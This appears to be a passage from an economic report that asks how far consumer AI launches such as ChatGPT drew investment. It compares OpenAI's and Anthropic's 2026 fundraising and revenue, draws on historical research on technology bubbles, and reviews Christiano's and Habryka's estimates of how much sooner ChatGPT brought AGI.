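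Revenue by customer size gives a firmer estimate of the consumer share. According to Sacra, 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together provided 74% of revenue. Almost all of these must be organisations, since few individuals spend that much on a chatbot. Consumers therefore provided at most about 26%, and the true share is lower because the remaining 40 million or so customers include many small companies.

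Even so, those 40 million customers paid about $9 billion, which is a large consumer and small-business trade. The average of roughly $230 each is close to the price of a year on Anthropic's cheapest monthly plan for individuals. Anthropic's case therefore shows how much investment a developer can attract when most of its sales are to businesses, but not how much it could attract with no public product.

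The number of large customers grew quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes that only 950 were spending at that level a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, and that nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic could therefore reach many companies without being well known to the public. Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT.

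### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private when they raised money in spring 2026. OpenAI announced its round in a blog post on 31 March, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) announced its own on 28 May.

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
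| Raised | $122bn | $65bn |
| Valuation, including the new money | $852bn | $965bn |
| Part that was conditional or promised earlier | $35bn from Amazon, conditional | $15bn from cloud companies, promised earlier |
| Revenue at the time | $2bn a month | More than $47bn a year |
| Main investors | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |

The totals overstate OpenAI's fundraising lead. Without the conditional and earlier money, OpenAI raised $87 billion and Anthropic $50 billion. OpenAI's money also came mainly from companies rather than investment funds. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, together 90% of the round. Amazon and Nvidia both sell computing to OpenAI. So the company with the most famous consumer product in AI relied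 mostly on a few very well-informed corporate investors. Individuals investing through banks provided a little over $3 billion, according to Chowdhry's *OpenAI*.

Investors valued OpenAI at about 36 times its yearly revenue ($852 billion ÷ $24 billion) and Anthropic at about 21 times. OpenAI's higher multiple might reflect ChatGPT's enormous audience, from which the company had only begun to earn advertising revenue. It might also reflect timing, since OpenAI had negotiated its deal over several months while Anthropic's sales were multiplying. The companies may also count revenue differently, which could explain part of the gap.

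The pair shows that by 2026 a developer could raise tens of billions of dollars without a mass-market hit. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about consumer launches, that investors put that much money only into products that are popular with the public.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic does not measure how much consumer launches increase investment, because the two companies share a market. If ChatGPT persuaded investors to put an extra $100 billion into frontier developers, split evenly between the two companies, the comparison would show no effect, even though the consumer launch had caused all of the extra investment. Anthropic's customers also learned what chatbots could do partly from ChatGPT, and some presumably bought Claude because their staff were already using a rival chatbot at home.

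Competition between the two companies creates the opposite error. Sacra notes that businesses often use both suppliers and move work between them as new models come out. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to payment data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By the third quarter it was losing ground again, which the commentator Mowshowitz attributes mainly to the relative quality of the models in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A dollar that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic widens the gap between them by two dollars and adds nothing to the total. The companies also differ in age, founders, models and reputation for safety. OpenAI also sells a lot to businesses, and its coding agent had more than 2 million weekly users by March 2026, five times as many as three months before, according to Converge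 Digest.

### Business releases that made headlines

Two Anthropic releases in early 2026 show that a product can influence the public or the markets even when most people cannot use it or have no reason to.

In January Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and carries out office tasks. At the end of the month it added plug-ins for specific business tasks, including legal work. On 3 February shares in software and data companies fell sharply. Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal information, each lost more than 10%, and by one widely quoted estimate the day's losses totalled about $285 billion. The plug-ins were mostly packaged instructions and connections to other programs, and they ran on models that Anthropic already sold.

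ChatGPT had similarly changed people's view of an existing capability by repackaging it. A lawyer or a fund manager could immediately understand a tool for reviewing contracts. If the plug-ins caused the fall, then a use that investors recognise closes the perception gap, whether or not the public can try it. The cause is uncertain, though, because software shares had been weak for months, and these are raw price changes from a period when many companies were reporting results. The fall also lowered the value of companies that AI might replace, and did not by itself put money into developing AI.

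Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April, is the stronger example of a model drawing attention from people who could not use it. The press covered it widely, though only a few dozen organisations had access at first. Some of the coverage was rightly sceptical, because most people could not check Anthropic's claims about the security flaws the model had found, and warnings about such flaws help a company that sells tools for finding them. A restricted release can widen the perception gap because the public cannot try the model and be disappointed by its mistakes, which ChatGPT's users found within hours.

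It is much harder to tell whether Mythos drew investment. Anthropic raised its $65 billion seven weeks after announcing Mythos, but its sales had already risen from a yearly rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That growth came too early for a restricted preview to have contributed much. When Anthropic announced the funding, it credited demand from businesses and named Claude Code and Cowork, but not Mythos. Some investors may still have taken Mythos as proof that Anthropic led the field.

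Anthropic's later releases Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are, according to Sacra, the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Investors can therefore judge much of what Mythos does from Fable, so later versions of Mythos are a weaker test of how public visibility alone affects investment.

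### Attention and revenue as signals

Investors, including inexperienced ones, respond quickly to public attention, as the rise in AI-related crypto tokens after ChatGPT's launch suggested. Revenue takes longer to appear but is harder to misinterpret. In principle, it is also more useful for financing computing, because a bank may lend against a five-year contract with a customer who can pay but will not lend against a product's fame.

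PitchBook relied on this distinction in June 2026 when it gave Anthropic its highest score for quality of revenue. It contrasted Anthropic with consumer businesses, where customer retention is "behavioral rather than contractual". The later filings make the contrast look weaker. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, according to Sacra, less than 2% of the roughly $895.4 billion that Anthropic had itself committed to purchases and leases. Those commitments were mainly for computing, and many ran into the 2030s.

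Most business customers pay for what they use and can leave. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. One start-up founder told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential".

Even the headline revenue figures are less solid than they sound. Anthropic announces "run-rate revenue", a yearly figure that it calculates by multiplying the last 28 days of pay-as-you-go sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison 2026). A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. If all of that fell within one 28-day period, the mistake would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate. The quarterly revenue in Anthropic's filings is not scaled up,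 and it broadly supports the announced growth. But investors in the May round were buying into a private company whose accounts became public only in October.

Anthropic's computing contracts are supported mostly by shareholders' money and the expectation of growth. The company had raised $141.1 billion by June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its customers were paying for nearly all of its running costs, and it took in $6.6 billion more from operations than it spent on them in the first nine months of the year. The investors' money therefore serves as a reserve for the commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. About 70% of the $630 billion of computing deals listed in the first filing cannot be cancelled, Tully notes, so Anthropic must pay for those whether or not its customers keep buying.

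Anthropic signs the long contracts that lenders like, but as a customer of cloud companies. A cloud company can show a bank Anthropic's promise to pay and borrow against it to build a data centre. Investors' confidence in a developer thus becomes contracted revenue for its suppliers. Sales to businesses can therefore lead to a great deal of new computing capacity even when those businesses have promised little.

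The difference in who responds to each signal has also narrowed. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November listing for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is up to about $16 billion of the $81.3 billion total (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), several times what OpenAI raised from individuals in March. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and lost more than half of that gain by mid-afternoon. Anthropic's amount is probably larger because it sold shares on a stock exchange, while OpenAI sold them privately. Still, a developer that sells mainly to businesses cannot assume that only experts will invest in it.

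### Did the consumer channel matter mainly while investors had doubts?

Anthropic's early accounts offer some support for this idea. In 2023 it had $41 million of revenue, and Amazon alone agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Anthropic's own sales couldn't justify that sum, so investors had to judge demand from other evidence, the best of which was the number of people using ChatGPT. Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 but chose not to release it then, so it gained from OpenAI's consumer launch rather than its own. Amazon had other motives too, including winning a large customer for its cloud and chips.

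Two years later, investors could look at Anthropic's own sales, and its valuations followed them closely. By then, investors would have learned much less from a chatbot's popularity. The market's quick reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026, without a hit app, also suggests this. On this view, ChatGPT's launch affected funding most in 2023 and 2024, when the technology had many users and little revenue.

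Any weakening of the consumer channel is hard to separate from progress in the technology, because investors' doubts faded as the models improved. A better model in 2023 might have won business customers sooner and made ChatGPT's popularity less important even then. Investors also still have doubts. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed amid fears of an AI bubble. The company's third-quarter results showed slower growth and a return to an operating loss. By late 2026 the doubt had shifted from whether anyone wanted these systems, as in 2023, to whether customers would pay enough to cover hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts. Another popular free product would do little to settle that question.

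## What past technology booms show about products the public can use

Investors have rushed into new technologies many times before. Some were products anyone could use, while others were used mainly by factories, armies or telephone companies. If public use draws speculative money, consumer technologies should have boomed more often than the others. Most histories of financial bubbles can't be used to test this because they cover only technologies that boomed, and public excitement may have been just as common around those that didn't.

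### Comparing booms with non-booms

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Goldfarb and Kirsch, 2019) avoids this problem by starting from a list of important inventions instead of a list of bubbles. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied how companies brought 58 major innovations to market, mostly from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, along with what the press wrote about each one and who could invest. They identified conditions that tended to accompany a boom, then tested them on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. This is why the publisher's description gives a total of 88 technologies, while other accounts of the book mention only the original 58.

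Goldfarb and Kirsch call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust". They call it a bubble if many inexperienced investors were buying at the time and a widely shared story supported the prices. Four factors make a bubble more likely.

One is uncertainty about who will profit from the technology and how. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmitting equipment. Department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast programmes to sell radio sets. Investors could believe in different ways of making money, which raised demand for radio shares in general.

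Investors also need something to buy. They can bet directly on a technology through a pure play, a company whose fortunes depend almost wholly on it. Shares in a company with many other products are a much weaker bet on that technology.

A strong narrative leads many people to expect the same future, and it often takes hold after a dramatic event. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, 127 aviation-related companies went public.

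The last factor is inexperienced investors, who can include professionals new to a field. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

The framework scores technologies from 0 to 8, where 8 means conditions most favour a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch compared these conditions with share prices and found a boom and bust in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and no speculation in insulin. They also discuss technologies that seemed likely to produce a bubble but never did. Their university's press release, the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), therefore overstates the result by implying the four conditions worked "in every instance".

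The definition of a bubble also limits what the book can prove. If an episode counts as a bubble only when inexperienced investors are buying, then every bubble will involve them. A more informative test is whether these investors were also present in booms and busts generally, and absent when prices were stable.

### How public use fits in

Public use can strengthen two of the four factors, though it is not one of them. People tend to invest in things they know, so a product they use can bring inexperienced investors into the market. It also makes a story about the future easier to believe. Goldfarb and Kirsch give the example of the Nipkow disk of 1885, which was essential to the later development of television but did little to excite the public. By contrast, anyone with a receiver could understand the appeal of radio when a station broadcast the Metropolitan Opera in 1922.

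In Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019), Goldfarb warns people to be "very careful about investing in something that you use". Users can tell that a product is useful, but they may not see how hard it is to make money from it. In the 1990s, for example, people saw that websites for sending electronic invitations were useful and invested millions of dollars in them. According to Goldfarb, they all lost money because it was hard to get paid for the service.

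A popular product can also make a bubble less likely by reducing uncertainty. Once millions of people use it, investors no longer have to guess whether anyone wants it. ChatGPT removed much of that doubt, but it left investors unsure whether the profits would go to model developers, chip makers, cloud companies or businesses that use AI. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's reasoning, this remaining uncertainty encourages speculation, because investors can agree that a technology matters and still disagree about which shares to buy.

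The early history of electric lighting helps separate the effect of public attention from the effect of access to shares. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps that people could see from miles away. Newspapers covered the event widely, but no bubble followed. Wealthy local businessmen financed Brush's company and its offshoots privately, and their shares rarely traded. Perhaps forty dubious promoters tried to raise money for lighting companies in the city, apparently with little success.

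The same technology was part of a bubble in London three years later. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May the company that held Brush's British rights lost £600,000 in market value in three days. Londoners had seen the new lights too, but small investors there had much better access to lighting shares. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies, charged low commissions and gave traders up to two weeks to pay.

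The public could see electric light in both cities, so visibility alone cannot explain the difference. Access to shares is a good explanation, though probably not the only one. British newspapers presented electric lighting as an investment opportunity, while American papers focused on the marvel of the light.

### Radio and the telephone

Radio is one of the best examples of an investment boom around a consumer product. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share in RCA cost $43 in January 1926 and $568 at its peak in September 1929, a 13-fold rise. By 1932 it cost $15, 97% below the peak. Even with dividends included, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when RCA was making most of its money from television.

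The timing does not suggest a quick reaction to a launch. More than three years after the opera broadcast, RCA's shares still cost only $43, so most of the rise came when radio was already familiar. The whole American stock market also more than doubled between early 1926 and September 1929, then collapsed. RCA rose much further than the market, but some of its rise and fall had nothing to do with radio.

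Investors were slower to take an interest in the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated it in 1876, but in mid-1879 the National Bell Telephone Company could still get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. It was then in a legal dispute with Western Union, the leading telegraph company and a potential competitor in telephones. The two companies settled and agreed to stay out of each other's businesses. Within months, National Bell was selling shares for $600.

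That figure exaggerates the jump somewhat, because it applied only to the last 500 shares. National Bell raised $430,000 from 2,000 shares, an average of $215 each. Still, easier access to telephones cannot plausibly explain a 12-fold rise in a few months. Investors seem to have paid more mainly because a powerful rival had agreed not to compete.

Most of the public could not have invested anyway. Twelve of National Bell's 338 shareholders owned 56% of the company. The others held more than 11 shares each on average, worth over $1,100 at face value, or about three times what an average American worker earned in a year. After trading became easier, the price of telephone shares roughly doubled to $296 between October 1881 and March 1883, then halved by the summer of 1884. Goldfarb and Kirsch cannot tell from the surviving records whether the earlier jump to $600 was a bubble or a reasonable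 reaction to good news.

### The internet boom

In the late 1990s, investors could easily try the products of the companies whose shares they were buying. Anyone considering shares in the online shop eToys could order a toy from it. In February 2000 the stock market valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. Yet eToys had taken in only $30 million in all of 1999, about what Toys "R" Us took in each day. By the time eToys shut down in March 2001, its shares had fallen from $86 to 9 cents.

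Goldfarb and Kirsch date the acceleration of the internet boom to Netscape's flotation, its first sale of shares to the public, rather than to a product launch. Netscape's browser had already brought the web to wide attention in 1994, but the browser alone did not let investors buy into a business focused purely on the internet, as the flotation did on 9 August 1995. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares closed at 1,005 that day, peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, a loss of 77% from its peak.

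The dot-com boom shows that investors may get excited about consumer products that few people use, since many internet companies raised money with few customers. A guest on The Ringer's *Everybody Thinks AI Is a Bubble. What If They're Wrong?* (2025) recalls that hardly anyone used most of these companies' sites, and that Pets.com spent $150 million to reach sales of $600,000 a month. ChatGPT had far more users, so it gave investors much better evidence of demand.

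By the late 1990s, a company's share price could jump just because it took a name that sounded like an internet business. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares earned a total abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online, and the researchers found no sign that it faded afterwards.

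A new name gives the public no new product to use, so these gains cannot be a response to one. They resemble the early 2023 rise in shares of companies with little connection to ChatGPT. The study shows how far enthusiasm can spread once a boom has begun, but it cannot show whether consumer products started the boom.

### Booms without consumer products, and consumer products without booms

The table compares what the public could do with several technologies and whether small investors could bet on them directly.

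| Technology | What the public could do with it | Could small investors bet on it directly? | What happened to share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc lighting, Cleveland, from 1879 | See it in a public square | Hardly | No bubble |
| Arc lighting, London, 1882 | See it in prominent places | Yes | Bubble |
| Insulin, 1920s | Use it as a medicine | Hardly | No speculation |
| Radio, 1920s | Listen at home | Yes | Boom and bust |
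| Aviation, late 1920s | Mostly watch it and read about it | Yes | Boom and bust |
| Polyester, from the 1950s | Wear it | Hardly | No boom and bust |
| Electronics, around 1960 | Use some products, though the military was a major buyer | Yes | Boom and bust |
| Biotechnology, 1980 | Nothing yet | Yes | Boom |
| Fibre-optic networks, late 1990s | Use them indirectly, through the internet | Yes | Boom and bust |

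In these cases, investors' access to suitable shares matches the outcome better than public use does. But these are only a handful of well-known examples, and the pattern might be weaker in a different selection.

Electronics companies boomed around 1960 even though many of them sold to the armed forces. Goldfarb and Kirsch expect consumer products to attract more investors, and they treat this boom as an exception. They suggest that the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in 1957, may have focused attention on the industry. The biotechnology company Genentech went public in October 1980 at $35 a share, and the price briefly reached $88 that day. Regulators did not approve the first medicine made with its technology until 1982. Investors could easily understand the hope of new cures even without a product to try.

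Fibre-optic networks are a less clear exception. Telecommunications companies bought most of the capacity, and few internet users knew whose cables carried their messages. But investors expected the networks to be profitable because they thought the public would use the internet much more. A consumer product can therefore encourage a boom among the companies that supply its infrastructure, as ChatGPT may have done for Nvidia.

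Aviation shows that a technology can fascinate the public even when few people use it. Most Americans had never flown when Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic, but they could follow the flight in the newspapers. This supports the idea that a widely publicised restricted model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, could excite investors without a public release.

Insulin saved the lives of children with diabetes, and millions of people wore polyester, but neither set off a boom. Few investors could bet directly on either one. Eli Lilly, the main American producer of insulin, was privately owned in the 1920s, and polyester came from large chemical companies that sold many other products.

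The strongest evidence that visibility matters comes from a larger statistical study, *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018). It tested for bubbles in the shares of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found them in 73% of cases, or about 37. Bubbles were larger when the public knew more about an innovation as it came to market. They were also larger for more radical innovations and for those that could support other industries. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) gives the example of smartphones, which created a market for apps.

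This result is stronger evidence for an effect of public attention than of public access, because people can know about an aircraft or a medicine that they have never used. Attention may also partly reflect an invention's importance, and investors could be responding to that instead. And if almost three-quarters of major innovations have a bubble, AI would have been likely to have one even if OpenAI had sold its models only to businesses.

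The historical evidence suggests that public visibility tends to make a boom larger and may make one more likely. Visibility alone is a poor predictor, because booms and widely used consumer products have each occurred without the other. None of these studies compares a consumer release with a business release of the same technology.

### Higher share prices, more investment and more rivals

A share price boom affects racing only if it changes how much developers spend or how many of them compete. A high share price helps a company only if it sells new shares, borrows more cheaply or uses its shares to pay staff or buy other companies. For example, a company whose shares are worth $1 billion raises $100 million by selling new shares equal to a tenth of its existing ones. If its share price doubled before the sale, it would raise $200 million.

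Companies seem to take advantage of high share prices. Sorescu and colleagues found that the companies behind major innovations usually raised new money from shareholders during bubbles, and raised more in larger bubbles. This supports a link from enthusiasm to investment, although the companies may also have had better uses for the money then.

The link from share prices to competition is less reliable. Bell's shares jumped in 1879 after the company and its strongest potential rival agreed not to compete. Dozens of companies entered radio in the early 1920s, years before RCA's share price peaked. In Cleveland, Brush's success encouraged new electrical companies even though the public could hardly buy shares in them. Counting only share price bubbles would miss much of the competition in these industries.

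A bubble can even slow a technology. After the London lighting bubble, Parliament, with support from gas companies, passed a law that delayed the spread of electric light. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit. British companies also lost years of experience with the new systems.

Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that entrepreneurs founded 50,000 internet companies between 1998 and 2002. But in an earlier paper with David Miller, *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?*, they argued that investors had put too much money into too few of them. The popular belief that a company had to "get big fast" favoured large bets on a small number of firms. Today's AI funding resembles this pattern, with most of it going to a few developers.

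Share prices in a bubble may also make it easier to finance several companies that cannot all succeed. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) used over a million patents to compare how much an innovation raised its creator's share price with what happened later. During bubbles, the rise was 40% larger than later outcomes justified. Competitors' share prices barely moved, although the innovation hurt their profits.

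If investors overlook competition in this way, they may value each developer as though the others posed little threat. All of them could then raise money for a contest that only a few can win. However, shares in the rival developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell sharply in reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026, so investors were paying close attention to competition at least in that case.

Speculative investment need not be wasteful for society. In a working paper, the economist Randall Morck (2021) argues that companies normally invest too little in research because others receive much of the benefit. He suggests that occasional manias may help make up for this, even though many investors lose money. The argument is weaker when developing a technology faster creates serious risks for other people, because companies don't bear all of that harm either.

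### Applying the framework to AI

In WIRED's *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All* (2025), Brian Merchant reports that Goldfarb applied the framework to AI and gave it a score of 8 out of 8. The score is an informed judgement of how favourable conditions were for a bubble in autumn 2025, and it does not measure how far prices had risen above what AI companies were worth.

Conditions were less favourable when ChatGPT came out. Small investors had no good way to buy shares in a company focused solely on AI, and well-informed technology companies supplied most of the money that reached leading developers in 2023.

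By late 2026 the public could buy shares in Anthropic and some of its Chinese rivals. A popular launch could therefore have a larger effect on a developer's finances, because small investors who notice an important model can now buy shares in the company that made it. But professional investors no longer seem to need a hit app to notice such a model, which could reduce the effect. It is unclear which change matters more.

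Some comparisons put less weight on the product. The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky groups AI with canals, railways, electrification and fibre-optic networks, all of which attracted more money than they could justify and often left useful assets behind. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (2026), he names government, technology, property and credit as the usual drivers of Western financial bubbles, and considers AI unusual because all four are at work. If so, cheap credit or government support could keep data centre spending high even after the public lost interest in new chatbots.

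AI could be useful even if it is in a bubble, just as radio was useful despite RCA's collapse. In a conversation published in Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" but expects it to raise productivity significantly.

Goldfarb's warning about AI also predates ChatGPT, by almost four years. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a February 2019 interview, he said a bubble was forming in machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Such judgements can be wrong or very early. Goldfarb also thought Tesla was overvalued, and its share price rose more than tenfold over the next two years.

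## How much of the money would have come without ChatGPT

By late 2022, language models were improving quickly, Microsoft was already negotiating with OpenAI, and Google and Anthropic had chatbots they had not released to the public. Some of the money that followed ChatGPT would have reached AI developers anyway. One of the earliest attempts to work out how much appeared in the comments under a blog post in early 2023.

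*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) is a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI until the start of 2021, was answering critics who thought it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One of them was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Neither was neutral, since Christiano was defending his own research and Habryka had argued for two years that this research was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Their numbers are guesses, but they show what the disagreement depends on.

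### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. He expected most of the increase to come from Google redirecting money internally and from new investment across the industry. He was not referring to the $10 billion that Microsoft was reportedly putting into OpenAI.

When Christiano challenged the figure, Habryka checked it against total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought about $100 billion of this was in start-ups and other new organisations and the rest was inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He also thought that annual investment varies by about 50%, depending on the market and on which products succeed, and that products account for about half of this variation. By that estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion depends on products. ChatGPT's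 $10 billion would be 20% of the lower figure or 8% of the higher one, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the most successful AI product of recent years. He would not have been surprised by a share of 40%.

Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had reached 100 million users. OpenAI's own figures were reportedly much lower, so part of that increase may be based on an incorrect user count.

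Habryka also guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than ChatGPT did. OpenAI released GPT-3 only to developers, so even Habryka, who thought ChatGPT had done a lot of harm, believed AI could attract money without a consumer launch. Venture funding for model developers in 2020 and 2021 shows little sign of such a large effect, but GPT-3 may have raised investment more slowly, by persuading other laboratories to train larger models.

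### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought RLHF had made only a modest difference to the model's quality. He attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to OpenAI training it to talk directly with users, making it much easier to try, and releasing it when few people realised how far language models had come since GPT-3.

Christiano's main point was that the perception gap "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably with GPT-4 if not with ChatGPT. On that view, ChatGPT only closed the gap earlier, so he wanted to measure how much investment it had brought forward and by how long, rather than count all the investment that followed. He still thought it reasonable to call the launch a very destructive decision.

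Part of the disagreement was about definitions, because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting AI investment. If the claim was that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%, Christiano was probably happy to agree.

### Why the effects need not add up to 100%

Christiano had first objected that Habryka's way of reasoning assigns too much credit in total. OpenAI's existence, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3 all influenced AI investment, but he argued that such causes can together explain only 100% of the variation.

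He later pointed out that this rule applies to variances, not to the effects themselves. A variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes that each add or remove $10 billion would produce that standard deviation, because 100 × 10² = 100². The sizes of the separate effects total $1,000 billion, but many of the increases and decreases cancel out.

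Habryka admitted that he had also got the math slightly wrong. If his $50 billion to $125 billion is a standard deviation, an independent $10 billion effect explains between 0.6% (10² ÷ 125²) and 4% (10² ÷ 50²) of the variance, far less than the 8% to 20% he had calculated. The correction leaves more room for other causes alongside his $10 billion effect, but it is not evidence that the $10 billion figure is right.

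Another commenter gave an example in which effects add up to more than the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for the whole company, and their effects sum to twice its value. ChatGPT and Google's competitive reaction may have depended on each other in this way. Effects can also add up to less than the total. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 could each have alerted investors alone, removing either one would have changed little, even if the two together changed a great deal. Christiano's argument works only to the extent that GPT-4, or a rival's chatbot, could have alerted investors in ChatGPT's place.

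### From money to time

Both men ended up measuring the harm by how much sooner the launch would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Much of the difference arises because Habryka counted the money ChatGPT attracted as three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. He guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on AGI research, and he thought a good part of the money ChatGPT attracted would go to AGI research.

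Suppose 10% of ordinary AI investment pays for AGI research and the rest pays for applications, and a dollar spent on applications has a tenth of the effect of a dollar spent on AGI research. The average dollar then has 19% of the effect of a dollar spent on AGI research (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). For the extra money to have three times the average effect, 52% of it would have to pay for AGI research, and for five times, 94%. A share of 52% is plausible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI alone took over a third of worldwide AI funding in 2023, but 94% is hard to believe given how many companies used the boom to build applications.

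A simple model, which neither of them used, can convert a rise in investment into time. Suppose investment grows by a factor *G* each year and a launch permanently raises it by a fraction *p*. Investment then reaches every later level sooner, by

time moved forward (in years) = ln(1 + *p*) ÷ ln(*G*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses two growth rates from the capital expenditure of the four large technology companies, 84% for the year to the third quarter of 2026 and 28% for 2020 to 2022. The last two rows apply Habryka's multiplier to the rises of 2% and 5%.

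| Permanent rise in investment | If investment grows 84% a year | If investment grows 28% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 5% | 4.2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 6% (2% × 3) | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 25% (5% × 5) | 19 weeks | 47 weeks |

At the faster growth rate, the model roughly reproduces both estimates. A 2% to 5% rise in investment saves about two to four weeks, which is within Christiano's range, and the multiplier raises this to 5 to 19 weeks, which covers Habryka's. At the slower rate, a 5% rise saves 10 weeks even without a multiplier, because investment would have taken longer to reach the same level without the launch.

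The results probably overstate how much progress would speed up, because in the model progress keeps pace with spending. Christiano thought a 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks, partly because researchers' skill also limits progress and extra money brings diminishing returns.

He expected less than a week if the rise lasted for only one year. The same model can explain why if we assume that progress depends on all the money spent so far. When spending grows 84% a year, a 5% rise for a single year puts total spending about two weeks ahead by the end of that year. Three years later, the lead shrinks to about two days because the later spending is so much larger.

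A launch that raises the growth rate has the opposite pattern. Suppose investment would have grown 74% a year without the launch and grows 84% a year with it. After *T* years it is ahead by

*T* × (ln 1.84 ÷ ln 1.74 − 1) years

or about five weeks after one year and 16 weeks after three. The lead keeps growing for as long as the higher rate lasts. A launch could do this if it started a cycle in which better products bring in revenue, revenue pays for computing and computing produces better products. But if that cycle would have started a few months later anyway, the launch moved it forward by those months and no more.

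Christiano also argued that if people underestimate AI for longer, developers spend less at first, but spending then rises faster once people realise their mistake. He thought this catching up would cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress, and that abrupt growth from a low base was more dangerous than gradual growth. The calculations above do not allow for catching up, so they may overstate how much time a quieter release would have gained.

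### Would the gap have closed by the spring?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have impressed investors as much, they discovered language models 15 weeks earlier because of ChatGPT. Spending would have moved forward by the full 15 weeks only if it depended entirely on how long investors had known about the models. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already had money and were training models, so their research would have continued during those weeks. If investment depends mainly on how capable the best visible model is, then without ChatGPT it would have mostly caught up once GPT-4 appeared. ChatGPT's lasting effect was probably to bring spending forward by somewhere between zero and 15 weeks.

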